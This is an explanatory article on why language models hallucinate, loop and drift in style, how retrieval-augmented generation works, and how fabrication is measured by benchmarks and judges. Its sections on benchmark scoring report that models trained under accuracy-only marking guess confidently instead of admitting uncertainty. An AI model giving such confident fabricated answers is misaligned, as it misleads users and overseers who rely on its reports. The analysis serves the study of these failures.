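# Hallucination, repetition and stylistic drift in language models, and whether retrieval grounding fixes them

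## The three failures and how retrieval-augmented generation works

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. People use these models to answer questions, summarise documents and draft letters. The results usually read well, but a model may state things that are false or unsupported, repeat itself, or lose the style its user asked for. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) gives the model documents to use when writing. Its developers widely offer it as a fix, especially for false statements.

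### How a language model writes

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In English, most tokens are whole words. Words in other languages are split into more tokens. In their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in a 12-word German title by Einstein.

Given a run of tokens, the model assigns a probability to every token that could follow. In the textbook's example, the text is "so long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. Decoding is the rule that picks one of them. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, "all". Sampling draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, so "all" comes up 44 times in 100 and "that" 8 times.

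Before sampling, systems often adjust the probabilities. A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens them. A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results to sum to one, which raises "all" to 0.58 and lowers "that" to 0.02. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens. Nucleus sampling keeps the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities reach a set total. With a total of 0.9, it drops "that" and keeps the other three.

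The model adds the chosen token to the text, then predicts again from the longer text. Its context is all the text it reads before writing the next token: the instructions, the conversation, any supplied documents and its own output so far. Because the context includes its own output, an early mistake, repetition or change of tone becomes part of what the model continues from.

The probabilities come from training, in which an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (up to trillions of numbers) until it predicts a vast body of text well. This process also stores facts in the weights. After the question of who wrote *The Origin of Species*, a good model assigns a high probability to "Charles", and after "Charles" to "Darwin". The facts a model can state without consulting a document are its parametric knowledge, and an answer given without search or supplied documents is called closed-book.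 Jurafsky and Martin list the drawbacks of relying on parametric knowledge: it stops at the date of training, it leaves out private material such as medical records and company files, and models often get facts wrong, sometimes even when the weights contain the right one.

### Three ways to go wrong

A hallucination is a fluent claim that is false or that no available source supports. For example, a user asks about the history of a small lighthouse, and the model replies that Admiral Josiah Crane ordered its construction in 1822, although no such admiral existed. The reply reads like a fact because training rewards probable text, and sentences about old lighthouses probably do contain admirals and dates.

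Another user asks for a camping list and gets "a tent, a torch, spare batteries, a torch, spare batteries, a torch", and so on until the system cuts the answer off. This is a repetition loop, in which the model keeps repeating the same tokens, phrases or reasoning steps, partly because each repeat in the context makes the next one more probable. The wording can vary, as when a model working through a problem checks the same sum again and again in slightly different words.

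A third user asks for a bedtime story in short, plain sentences. The story begins that way, but ten pages later the badger is "reassessing his logistical priorities". Style drift is a shift in tone, register or form, within one text or conversation, away from what the user asked for or the text first established. It happens as the original instruction becomes a smaller and more distant part of the context. Language drift is a closely related failure in which the model switches languages, for example by answering a Portuguese question in English.

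There is no obvious reason why a remedy for one of these failures should help with another. The looping camping list contains only sound advice, and the badger story makes no false claims about the world apart from its fiction about badgers, so both would pass a test that checks only facts.

### False claims and unsupported claims

The word "hallucination" can mean either of two faults. A factual error is a false claim, whatever the supplied documents contain. An unsupported claim is one that the supplied or cited source does not back, even if it is true.

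Grounding is the support that a given source provides for a claim. In the earlier lighthouse example, the model might be given a visitors' leaflet with the lighthouse's height and opening date. If a user asks what powers the lamp and the model answers "electricity", the answer is true but unsupported, because the leaflet contains nothing about the lamp. If the leaflet misprints 1817 as 1871 and the model repeats 1871, the answer is fully supported but false, because a grounded claim inherits the errors of its source. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives an example of a true answer that contradicts its source. The context dates the founding of Google to 2001, and the model answers 1998.

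Whether a true but unsupported answer counts as a failure depends on the job. In *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026) call it a "grounding violation". They work for CustomGPT.ai, which sells RAG systems, and they argue that a customer who buys one expects it to answer from the documents or say that it can't. If it falls back on parametric knowledge instead, the customer may not notice when the questions concern well-known public facts, since the weights often hold the right answer. But when the questions concern private files that the model never saw in training, the same fallback produces confident inventions.

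*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020), which introduced RAG, by contrast presents the same behaviour as an advantage, because the system could still give a correct answer when no retrieved passage contained one. That is surely right for a quiz, but Do Rosario and colleagues have the better argument for a law firm searching its own contracts.

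Published work also uses other names for these faults, often inconsistently. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) separates factuality (agreement with the world) from faithfulness (agreement with the input). It also separates "intrinsic" hallucinations, which contradict the input, from "extrinsic" ones, which the input neither supports nor refutes. If an article reports that US regulators approved an Ebola vaccine in 2019, a summary in which they rejected it contains an intrinsic hallucination, while one that adds a Chinese trial of a COVID-19 vaccine contains an extrinsic hallucination.

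But *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) describes a newer scheme in which "extrinsic" means unsupported by the text the model should have encountered in training. Jurafsky and Martin define a hallucination as a response unfaithful to the facts of the world, so the answer about the lamp would not count as one. Two hallucination rates may therefore count different things. Because one answer often mixes sound and unsound statements, careful checkers assess atomic claims, the smallest statements that can be checked separately.

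### The retrieval pipeline

RAG finds passages relevant to a request and places them in the model's context before it generates an answer. This doesn't require changing the model's weights.

A retrieval system first splits its documents into passages, before anyone asks a question. Lewis and colleagues split a 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each. OpenAI's *Retrieval*, a current guide for developers, gives a default of 800 tokens per passage, with 400 tokens of overlap between neighbours. Because of the overlap, a sentence cut off at the end of one passage usually appears whole in the next. A short passage may lack the surrounding text needed to understand it, while a long one takes up more of the context and makes the useful line harder to find.

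Next the system makes the passages searchable. The older method compares words, representing each passage as a list of word counts weighted to favor rare words. A word's rarity weight is the base-10 logarithm of the total number of documents divided by the number that contain the word. In Jurafsky and Martin's example from Shakespeare, "Romeo" occurs in 1 of 37 plays and scores 1.57, while "good" occurs in all 37 and scores zero because it can't help distinguish one play from another.

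The newer way uses embeddings. A neural network turns each passage into a long list of numbers, and it is trained so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. OpenAI illustrates the difference with the question "When did we go to the moon?" The sentence "The first lunar landing occurred in July of 1969" scores 0% on keyword similarity to the question but 65% on embedding similarity. A sentence about eating a moon cake scores 40% on keywords but only 28% on embeddings. The system stores the embeddings in an index, which lets it quickly find the ones nearest to the question's without comparing the question against every passage.

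The system has to turn the user's request into a search query, and the user's own wording is often a poor one. OpenAI's service can rewrite "I'd like to know the height of the main office building" as "primary office building height". Its file search tool also breaks a complicated question into several searches and runs them in parallel.

The system then embeds the query, scores the passages against it and keeps the best few. Lewis and colleagues retrieved 5 or 10 during training; OpenAI's service returns up to 10 by default and up to 50 if the developer asks. Many systems search by both keyword and embedding, then merge the two ranked lists, since an embedding search can miss an exact product code that a keyword search would catch. Some then rank the remaining passages again with a more careful method. Developers can also set a minimum score. A high minimum keeps out irrelevant passages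 but may also discard a useful one.

The software then combines the passages, the question and usually some instructions into a single prompt. A common instruction tells the model to answer from the passages and to decline if they do not contain the answer. Declining for lack of knowledge or evidence is called abstention. The model then generates its answer one token at a time, as it does any other text. Bousetouane (2026) writes in *AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone* that "retrieval is not automatically grounding". Nothing in the mechanism forces the model to use the passages, because both they and its parametric knowledge affect the probability of each token.

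Finally, many systems cite their sources. According to Anthropic's *Web search tool* documentation, each citation in a Claude search answer includes a web address, a title and up to 150 characters of the cited text. Citations can fail in two ways. In a reference failure, the source does not exist or the answer describes it wrongly. In a content failure, the source is real but does not contain what the answer attributes to it. Taking addresses directly from search results should make invented sources rare, but it does much less to prevent content failures, which a reader can catch only by opening the page.

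### The formula of Lewis and colleagues

The 2020 system had two trained parts, a retriever that scored passages and a generator that wrote text. Lewis and colleagues joined them in one expression for the probability of an answer:

$$p(y|x) \approx \sum_{z \in \text{top-}k} p_\eta(z|x)\, p_\theta(y|x,z)$$

Here x is the input, such as a question, y is a complete output, and z is one passage. The retriever assigns passage z the probability p(z|x) for this input, and p(y|x,z) is the probability that the generator produces y given x and z. The trained weights are η for the retriever and θ for the generator. The formula uses an "approximately equal" sign because the sum covers only the k best passages instead of all 21 million.

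Both terms have some structure inside. The retriever embeds the passage as d(z) and the question as q(x), multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products. The probability p(z|x) is proportional to the exponential of that total, so a somewhat better match earns a much larger share. The generator's term is a product over tokens:

$$p_\theta(y|x,z) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} p_\theta(y_i|x,z,y_{1:i-1})$$

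N is the number of tokens in the answer, y_i is the i-th token, and y_{1:i-1} is the sequence of tokens before it. This is ordinary next-token prediction with a passage added to the context.

In an example with invented numbers, a user asks when the lighthouse opened, and the right answer is 1817. The retriever gives a weight of 0.7 to a passage from a county history and 0.3 to one from a tourist blog. The generator gives "1817" a probability of 0.9 with the history and 0.2 with the blog, so the sum is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. If the retriever's two weights were swapped, the sum would fall to 0.41 with the same generator. A wrong answer can therefore become more probable than the right one because the retriever gave more weight to the wrong passage.

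In this version, which Lewis and colleagues call RAG-Sequence, the model computes the probability of the whole answer from each passage separately. Their other version, RAG-Token, takes the weighted sum at every token, so the first half of an answer can come from one passage and the second half from another. Suppose an answer has two tokens and the retriever weights two passages equally. The first passage gives the first token a probability of 0.9 and the second a probability of 0.1, and the other passage does the reverse. RAG-Sequence gives the answer a probability of 0.09, while RAG-Token gives it 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

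The training data did not label the right passage for each question. Training raised the probability of known correct answers by adjusting the generator and the part of the retriever that embeds questions. As a result, passages that helped produce those answers gained weight. The passage embeddings stayed fixed, so Wikipedia remained a separate, readable store that the system's owners could replace without retraining the model.

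Most later systems are simpler in that they drop the formula's explicit weighting of passages. *SoK*, a survey of the field by Mishra, Niroula and colleagues (2026), describes the standard pipeline, in which the generator reads all the retrieved passages at once. How much each passage counts is then determined inside the model, where a developer can't simply read it off.

### When the model runs the search

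The pipeline described so far searches once and then writes, which works badly when the second thing to look up depends on the result of the first search. To find which river runs through the birthplace of the lighthouse's architect, a system has to identify the architect, then the birthplace, then the river. A single search on the original question is unlikely to return all three.

Current systems can let the model control the search. Mishra and colleagues describe this as a loop. The system keeps a working memory, which at first holds only the user's question. At each step the model reads the memory and chooses whether to search, reason, use some other tool, or stop. The system adds the results to the memory, and the model takes them into account when it next chooses. When the model stops or reaches a fixed step limit, it writes the answer from what is in the memory.

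OpenAI's web search lets the model search, open a page and search within a page. Anthropic says Claude typically runs one to three searches for a single fact and ten or more for a comparison. Claude can also write code to filter the results so that only the relevant part enters the context. Microsoft still offers the older approach as a mode that sends the user's question straight to the search tool and writes an answer from the top results. It recommends this mode for quick lookups.

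According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude searches for recent events, prices and details that may have changed, but answers directly on established facts, mathematics and basic science. An answer from a model with search switched on may therefore be partly or wholly closed-book. OpenAI's service can list every page the model consulted, and that list is often longer than the list of citations, so a page can influence an answer without being cited.

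### What retrieval promises

Researchers have explicitly presented retrieval as a way to reduce fabrication. Lewis and colleagues wrote that grounding in Wikipedia makes the system "hallucinate" less, and Jurafsky and Martin describe retrieval as a way to help ensure that answers rest on a curated set of documents. They add that a user who can see the source passage can spot a wrong answer. A system could make errors easier to catch, however, without making them much less frequent.

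The 2020 paper offers very little on repetition. It claimed that its generated text was more "diverse" as well as more factual, measuring diversity by the share of distinct three-word sequences in the output. That measure is relevant to repetitive wording, but the paper does not claim that a model caught in a loop will get out of it.

The case that retrieval helps with style is even weaker. Bousetouane, who is affiliated with the agent-testing company ProofAgent.ai, argues that agents "drift" when their context is weak and names good grounding among the remedies, but this drift means an agent leaving its assigned role, not a story changing its tone. The hope for style is mostly an inference from how models work. They continue from their context, so well-chosen passages might keep the style consistent, while passages in the wrong style might change it.

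## Why language models make things up

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, the model gave three different dates, none of them in the right season.

Language models are trained in two main stages. Pretraining fits a model to a vast body of text, which yields a base model that can continue any passage. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, largely by rewarding the kinds of answer its developers want. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, argue that pretraining produces false statements even when the text contains no errors, and that post-training fails to remove them because the usual tests reward guessing. They support the claim about pretraining with a theorem, and the claim about post-training with an argument about incentives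 and some experiments.

### Generating a valid statement and checking one

A base model learns from text that isn't labeled true or false, but it still picks up spelling easily because spelling follows patterns. OpenAI's post *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares arbitrary facts to pets' birthdays. A program can learn to tell cats from dogs in photographs, but it can't learn to work out a pet's birthday from its photograph.

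Kalai and colleagues make this precise by comparing two tasks: generating a valid statement, and judging whether a given statement is valid. Their test for the second task is called Is-It-Valid. Half of its statements are valid ones drawn from the same source as the training text, and half are errors picked at random from all the plausible errors. Any language model can take the test, because it already assigns a probability to every statement. A statement counts as "valid" if its probability is higher than 1 divided by the number of possible errors. The theorem then says:

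$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here err is the probability that the model generates an error, and err_iiv is its error rate on the Is-It-Valid test. |V| is the number of valid statements and |E| is the number of errors. δ measures miscalibration, which is the gap between the total probability that the model assigns to the statements above the threshold and the total that the training source assigns to them.

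Suppose a model has to state a lighthouse keeper's birthday and its training text contains no clue. It spreads its probability evenly, so each date gets 1/365. There are 364 wrong dates, which puts the threshold at 1/364, so every date, including the right one, falls just below it. The model therefore rejects all the wrong dates but also rejects the right date, which makes up half the test, so err_iiv is 0.5. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The theorem gives a minimum error rate of 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which is also 99.7%.

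The proof has a case for each kind of mistake on the test. If the model wrongly accepts an error, it must also generate that error at least twice as often as it appears in the test. If the model wrongly rejects a valid statement, it gives that statement too little probability. In a calibrated model, the missing probability must go to other statements below the threshold, nearly all of which are errors.

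### Facts that appear once

Kalai and colleagues use an idea of Alan Turing's to estimate how often a model will face a question like the keeper's birthday. If a fifth of the entries in a large collection of birthday notices concern people who appear there only once, then roughly a fifth of the next notices will probably concern people who have not appeared at all. So if 20% of birthday facts occur exactly once in the training text, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The model may well have stored the dates that occurred once, but their number indicates how many other dates are missing from the text.

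The exact bound subtracts some corrections that shrink as the data grows. For a calibrated model, they lower the 20% floor to about 8% with a million training examples and to about 18% with 100 million. Kalai and colleagues describe a procedure that produces a calibrated model with an error rate close to the floor, so the bound could not be much higher in their setting.

This fits the pattern that models rarely get Einstein's birthday or a country's capital wrong but do badly on details from a single obituary. It fits invented references less well. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a revised version of the argument published in *Nature*, point out that most publications are mentioned several times, on web pages, in CVs and in other papers. Few of them should therefore be one-off facts, yet models are notorious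 for making up references. They suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. The theorem allows for these extra errors because it sets only a minimum error rate, but the count of one-off facts does not predict them.

Models can make errors even when they aren't missing any facts. DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in ten separate trials, although there is only one. Models read text as tokens, such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", instead of letters. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and counted correctly.

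### Why a model that can abstain need not hallucinate

The theorem assumes that the training text contains no errors. Real training text contains many, and models repeat some of them, but the assumption strengthens the result because it shows that models would hallucinate even with perfect data. The theorem also assumes that every plausible statement is either valid or an error, which leaves out vague or half-true statements. The result about one-off facts also assumes that the facts are random and independent, and that each can be written in only one way.

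Some theoretical work counts certain true statements as hallucinations. *Innovation* (2026) examines the framework that Kalai and Vempala published in 2024, which defines a "fact" as anything that the source of the training documents could produce. Under this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it generates a statement that is absent from Wikipedia, even a true one. That is closer to an unsupported claim than to a factual error. The 2025 theorem, which grew out of this framework, works for any chosen set of errors, including false statements.

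Calibration is the assumption that matters most for abstention. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because if the model gave too much or too little probability to the statements above the threshold, rescaling those probabilities would improve its predictions. But a finished assistant need not stay calibrated in this sense. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, an older model, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training.

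Suppose the training text gives the keeper's birthday 80% of the time and "I don't know" the other 20%. A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, because that answer counts as valid. On the Is-It-Valid test it wrongly rejects the right date, which carries a weight of 0.4, so the first term of the bound is 0.8. But δ is also 0.8, because the model gives "I don't know" a probability of 1 and the training text gives it 0.2. The two terms cancel, leaving a minimum error rate slightly below zero, so the bound doesn't rule out any error rate.

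The theorem therefore shows that a calibrated model must make some errors about facts it has no way to learn, but not that every model must hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that would never make anything up, though it would be a poor assistant. It answers a fixed set of questions from a database, uses a calculator for arithmetic, and says "I don't know" to everything else.

### Why guessing pays

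If models can abstain, post-training could in principle teach them to. Kalai and colleagues think the way tests are scored discourages this. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right scores p points on average, and abstaining scores 0. Guessing is therefore the better strategy whenever p is above zero, even for a birthday picked at random, where p is 1/365.

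A penalty for wrong answers changes this. Suppose a right answer still scores 1 and abstaining scores 0, but a wrong answer costs t/(1−t) points, where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. The average score for a guess is then

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only when p is greater than t. A threshold of 0.5 means a penalty of 1 point, 0.75 means 3 points and 0.9 means 9. (The 2025 paper misprints the penalty for 0.75 as 2.) A model with a 60% chance of being right expects 0.6 points from guessing when there is no penalty and 0.2 points when the penalty is 1. With a penalty of 3 it expects to lose 0.6 points, so it should abstain.

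Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used benchmarks for comparing models. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit at most. Such scoring can hide a large difference in error rates, as OpenAI's post shows with results from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. Accuracy alone puts the older model slightly ahead, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. With a penalty of 1 point for each wrong answer, the older model would score −51 per hundred questions and the newer one −4, both below the 0 that a model would get by never answering.

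The 2026 paper tests whether accuracy scores would discourage a developer from adopting a simple fix. The model answers each question twice, checks whether its answers agree, and abstains if they don't. Kalai and colleagues tried this with four leading models of the time on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions.

| Model | Accuracy without the fix | Accuracy with the fix | Score with a penalty of 1, without the fix | Score with a penalty of 1, with the fix |
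|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

For GPT-5, the fix cut wrong answers from about 44 per hundred questions to 14, but it also cut right answers by 7. Most users would probably accept that trade, even though it would lower the model's score on a leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy.

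Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question, so that a model can guess when guessing is harmless and abstain when it is not. When they did this with a penalty of 1, all four models scored better even without the fix. GPT-5's score, for example, rose from 0.05 to 0.18. But with penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the fix, so they were still guessing far too often for the stated penalties. The paper also acknowledges that users rarely say how sure they want a model to be before it answers.

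These experiments compare scoring rules on models that have already been trained. They show that scoring by accuracy favors the version that guesses more, as the arithmetic implies, and that the effect is large. They do not show how much of the guessing in today's models comes from developers trying to raise accuracy scores. Testing that would require training the same model under different scoring rules and comparing the results.

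### When a name looks familiar

Other researchers have looked inside models for the mechanism that determines whether they answer or abstain. *Do I Know This Entity?* used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into simpler recurring patterns, and found patterns that indicate whether a model recognises a person, film or other subject as one it can recall facts about. These patterns also affect the model's behaviour.

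In March 2025 Anthropic announced two papers on tracing such patterns, which it calls features, through its Claude models. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, its researchers found a group of "can't answer" features that seem to be on by default when a user asks a question. When they asked which sport is played by Michael Batkin, a name the model had no information about, these features stayed on and the model apologised for not knowing. When they asked about Michael Jordan, features linked to familiar names suppressed the "can't answer" group, and the model answered "basketball". When the model was given the sentence about Batkin to continue, without the usual chat format, it completed it with "pickleball".

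The researchers tested this explanation by changing the features directly. When they switched on the familiar-name features during the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed those features during the Jordan question, the model sometimes gave uncertain answers such as "Underspecified".

A real hallucination seems to work similarly. When the researchers asked the model to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. When they asked the same about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, it answered that it could not name one. Karpathy's name had weakly activated the familiar-name features, and when the researchers suppressed those features strongly enough, the model declined to answer about him too. Apparently the name was familiar enough to switch off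 the default, although the model could not recall a paper by him.

This is good evidence about a few prompts in one old, fairly small model. The researchers often had to change the features much more than they vary in normal use, and switching on the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make the model decline to answer the Jordan question. They concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

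If familiarity does stop models from abstaining, they should have more trouble with obscure real subjects than with invented ones. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) ran a relevant experiment in *HALLUHARD*, for which they wrote 350 short questions, 50 in each of seven groups. For art and research, they used the same question templates for obscure real items and invented ones. One question was about the dimensions of "Surface 6", a real work by Abir Karmakar, and another was about which gallery represents the invented "Fragments of the Lost Meridian". The obscure research papers had fewer than 50 citations each.

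The models abstained more often on the invented works and made up more answers about the obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that obscure works, unlike invented ones, leave a few traces in the training text, which puts the model in a "dangerous middle zone" where a guess has some chance of being right.

The result fits the circuit research but doesn't confirm it, because Fan and colleagues measured answers, not internal activity. The model may also decline partly because invented titles look invented. Extra reasoning had inconsistent effects. GPT-5.2 abstained much more often when it reasoned before answering, especially on obscure items, but the DeepSeek models showed the opposite trend.

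### How widely guessing varies

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures guessing with a benchmark of factual recall. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced it with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The firm defines a model's hallucination rate as

$$\frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partial} + \text{not attempted}}$$

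The rate is the share of wrong answers among all questions the model did not get fully right, including those it answered partially or not at all. The same formula applied to the SimpleQA results above gives 99% for o4-mini and 33% for gpt-5-thinking-mini.

When the AA-Omniscience benchmark launched, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that all but three models were more likely to answer a difficult question incorrectly than correctly. A year later, hallucination rates vary widely between models. On the current version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11% and Command A+ at 14%.

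Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 is the most accurate model, answering 68% of the questions correctly, but its net score is only 46, against 54 for Gemini 4 Carbon. If the net score is right answers minus wrong answers per hundred questions, Fable 5.1 gets about 22 wrong, which implies a hallucination rate of around 70%. The same calculation gives Gemini 4 Carbon about 59 right and 5 wrong. Carbon recalls fewer answers but is much more likely to decline when it can't recall one.

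The rate can also change quickly from one model to the next. In September 2026, using the previous version of the questions, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 92% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and accuracy did not fall. These figures can't be compared directly with the newer ones because version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy.

A low rate doesn't mean that a model can answer many questions correctly. In June 2026 the lowest rate on the firm's page, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model. OpenAI explains in its post how this can happen. A model with no Māori can easily decline a question in the language, while one with a little has to work out whether it has enough to answer. A high rate doesn't always mean many wrong answers, either. A model that gets 90 questions in a hundred right and guesses wrongly on the other 10 has a rate of 100%.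 One that gets 20 right, gets 16 wrong and declines the other 64 makes more errors but has a rate of 20%.

### What a supplied passage changes

A supplied passage can remove the difficulty that the theorem describes. The lighthouse keeper's birthday is an arbitrary fact when the model has to recall it. But if the context contains the keeper's obituary, the model can answer correctly by copying the date, a simple rule that it can learn much as it learns spelling. It then matters far less whether the date appeared in the training text, because the model relies more on reading and less on recall.

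Kalai and colleagues note that their result about scoring applies to any language model, including one with retrieval. If the search finds nothing useful, a guess still scores better on average than "I don't know" under right-or-wrong marking. Search also may not prevent errors such as miscounting the letters in a word.

If the obituary gives the keeper's age at death but not the birthday, the model's task is almost the same as before, except that its context now contains a page about the keeper. Judging by the circuit research, that page could even make the model less likely to abstain by making an unfamiliar name look familiar, though this is speculation. In the main HalluHard test, web search reduced fabrication but did not eliminate it, and a model may override even a passage that contains the answer.

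## How fabricated content is measured

To measure how much web search reduces fabrication, researchers have to count fabrications, which is hard in ordinary prose. A question about a birthday has one right answer, so a program can check the response against an answer key. But three paragraphs about a lighthouse might contain twenty statements, with no answer key to check them against. Seventeen might be true, two false, and one true but missing from the page it cites.

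Some tests check a model's claims against the web or the sources it cites. Others ask the model to summarize a text or answer a question from it, then check whether the text supports the output. Checking by hand is slow, so most tests use either a small program trained for the job or an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's output.

### One answer, claim by claim

Suppose a user asks about a lighthouse and the model, citing a county history, replies, "The lighthouse opened in 1817 and stands 31 metres tall. Its architect, Thomas Reeve, also designed the harbour wall."

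A checker first splits the reply into atomic claims. This reply has four: the lighthouse opened in 1817, the lighthouse is 31 metres tall, Thomas Reeve was its architect, and Reeve designed the harbour wall. Each claim has to make sense alone, because a search for "stands 31 metres tall" would find nothing useful. The checker then looks for evidence in the county history, which confirms the date and the architect but gives the height as 27 metres and doesn't mention a harbour wall. Two of the four claims are unsupported, so the fabrication rate is 50%.

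Another checker could get a different figure from the same reply. If council records show that Reeve did design the wall, a checker counting factual errors finds one in four claims, or 25%, while a checker counting claims unsupported by the cited history still finds two, or 50%. A checker that treats the whole sentence about Reeve as one claim finds two failures in three, or 67%.

### From search snippets to full sources

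The method goes back to FActScore, which Min and colleagues published in 2023 to measure "factual precision" in long answers, meaning the share of a model's claims that are accurate. In 2024, Wei and colleagues published the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (SAFE) and LongFact, a test that requires long answers.

SAFE, as Fan and colleagues describe it in their paper on the HalluHard test, uses a language model to split an answer into self-contained claims. For each claim, the model writes a Google query, reads the results and uses them to write a better query. After five rounds, it decides whether the results support the claim.

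SAFE reads only snippets, the few lines a search engine shows under each link. Snippets are enough to check facts found in any encyclopedia, but they can leave out the table or footnote that supports a claim, so SAFE may reject a true claim. An ambiguous snippet can lead it to accept a false one. LongFact has also become easy, and OpenAI's GPT-5 models hallucinate at a rate of around 1% on it even without web search.

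HalluHard is much harder. It has 950 opening questions on law, research, medical guidelines and programming, and another language model plays the user and asks two follow-ups. Outside programming, the model under test has to cite a source for each factual claim. The judge then works through these steps:

1. An extractor picks out claims that attribute particular content to a particular source.
2. For each claim, the judge runs up to five searches and stops early if it has enough evidence. After each search it can open about two web pages and one PDF, and read them in full.
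3. It keeps the passages most relevant to the claim, up to about 1,500 words.
4. It decides whether the source exists as described, and whether the source supports the claim. If it can't decide, it passes the claim to a model that can browse the web freely.

In step 3, the judge picks its passages with an embedding search, as a RAG system does, so it can also miss the right passage.

Step 4 separates reference failures from content failures. In one of the paper's examples, a model claimed that the SimpleQA questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge" and cited the SimpleQA paper. The citation correctly identified a real paper, but the claim was a content failure because SimpleQA requires answers that do not change over time.

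A claim counts as hallucinated if either check fails, and the rate is

$$H = \frac{\text{hallucinated claims}}{\text{extracted and verifiable claims}}$$

Under the instructions for legal questions, a claim that fails the reference check automatically fails the content check, because a nonexistent source can't support anything. Fan and colleagues used similar instructions for research and medicine. The content-failure rates therefore include the reference failures, so adding the two rates would count some claims twice.

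For programming, the judge checks the whole response for packages, functions or installation commands that do not exist, and fails the response if it finds even one. HalluHard's average across the four fields therefore combines the share of bad claims in three fields with the share of failed responses in programming.

### How well the judge agrees with people

To test the judge, Fan and colleagues asked two postgraduate students to check about 120 claims in ten responses to research questions, which took around ten hours. They then compared three automatic judges with the labels the students had settled on.

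| Comparison | Agreement on references | Agreement on content |
|---|---|---|
| The two students with each other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| HalluHard judge with the students | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| OpenAI model with web search, with the students | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| SAFE with the students | 94.0% | 81.8% |

The HalluHard judge did best on content, at about a third of the cost of the OpenAI model. But its lead over SAFE is roughly seven claims, all from the same ten responses, so the size of these gaps is very uncertain. The explanation for the lead is more convincing than the numbers. In half of the cases where SAFE got the content wrong and the new judge got it right, SAFE had too little of the source text. One claim concerned the effect of leptoquarks, which are hypothetical particles, on a rare decay. SAFE rejected it because the snippets described the cited review only in general terms, while the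 HalluHard judge read the review and found the passage that supported the claim.

Most of the other disagreements were about strictness. The judge failed one reference because it gave the article's last page as 644 instead of 645. It also rejected a claim about a book by the psychologist Carol Dweck because the model had illustrated her advice with sample questions that are not in the book. The OpenAI judge accepted the same claim as a fair paraphrase. The students disagreed with each other much like the judges did, with one looking for the claim's own terms in the source and the other accepting the same idea in different words.

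In a separate check, a person reviewed 100 of the judge's decisions on legal claims and agreed with 94% on references and 86% on content. Here the judge was sometimes too lenient, as when it accepted a general rule about puns in trademarks that the cited case does not contain. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel out in an average, so the judge's rates may be more accurate than its individual verdicts. It seems accurate enough to separate models that are twenty points apart, but its errors could easily produce a difference of two or three points.

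### Checking output against a supplied text

Checking is simpler when the model has worked from a supplied text, because the checker already has the evidence and only has to decide whether the text supports the output.

RAGTruth, a dataset that Niu and colleagues published in 2024, provides human judgments for this task. It contains responses from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral models that were asked to summarise articles, answer questions from passages, or write an overview of structured data. Annotators marked the exact words that the source did not support and classified each marked span. "Evident conflict" corresponds to an intrinsic hallucination and "baseless information" to an extrinsic one. If a leaflet gives a lighthouse's height as 27 metres, "31 metres" is an evident conflict, and "built of Cornish granite" is baseless information if the leaflet does not mention the stone.

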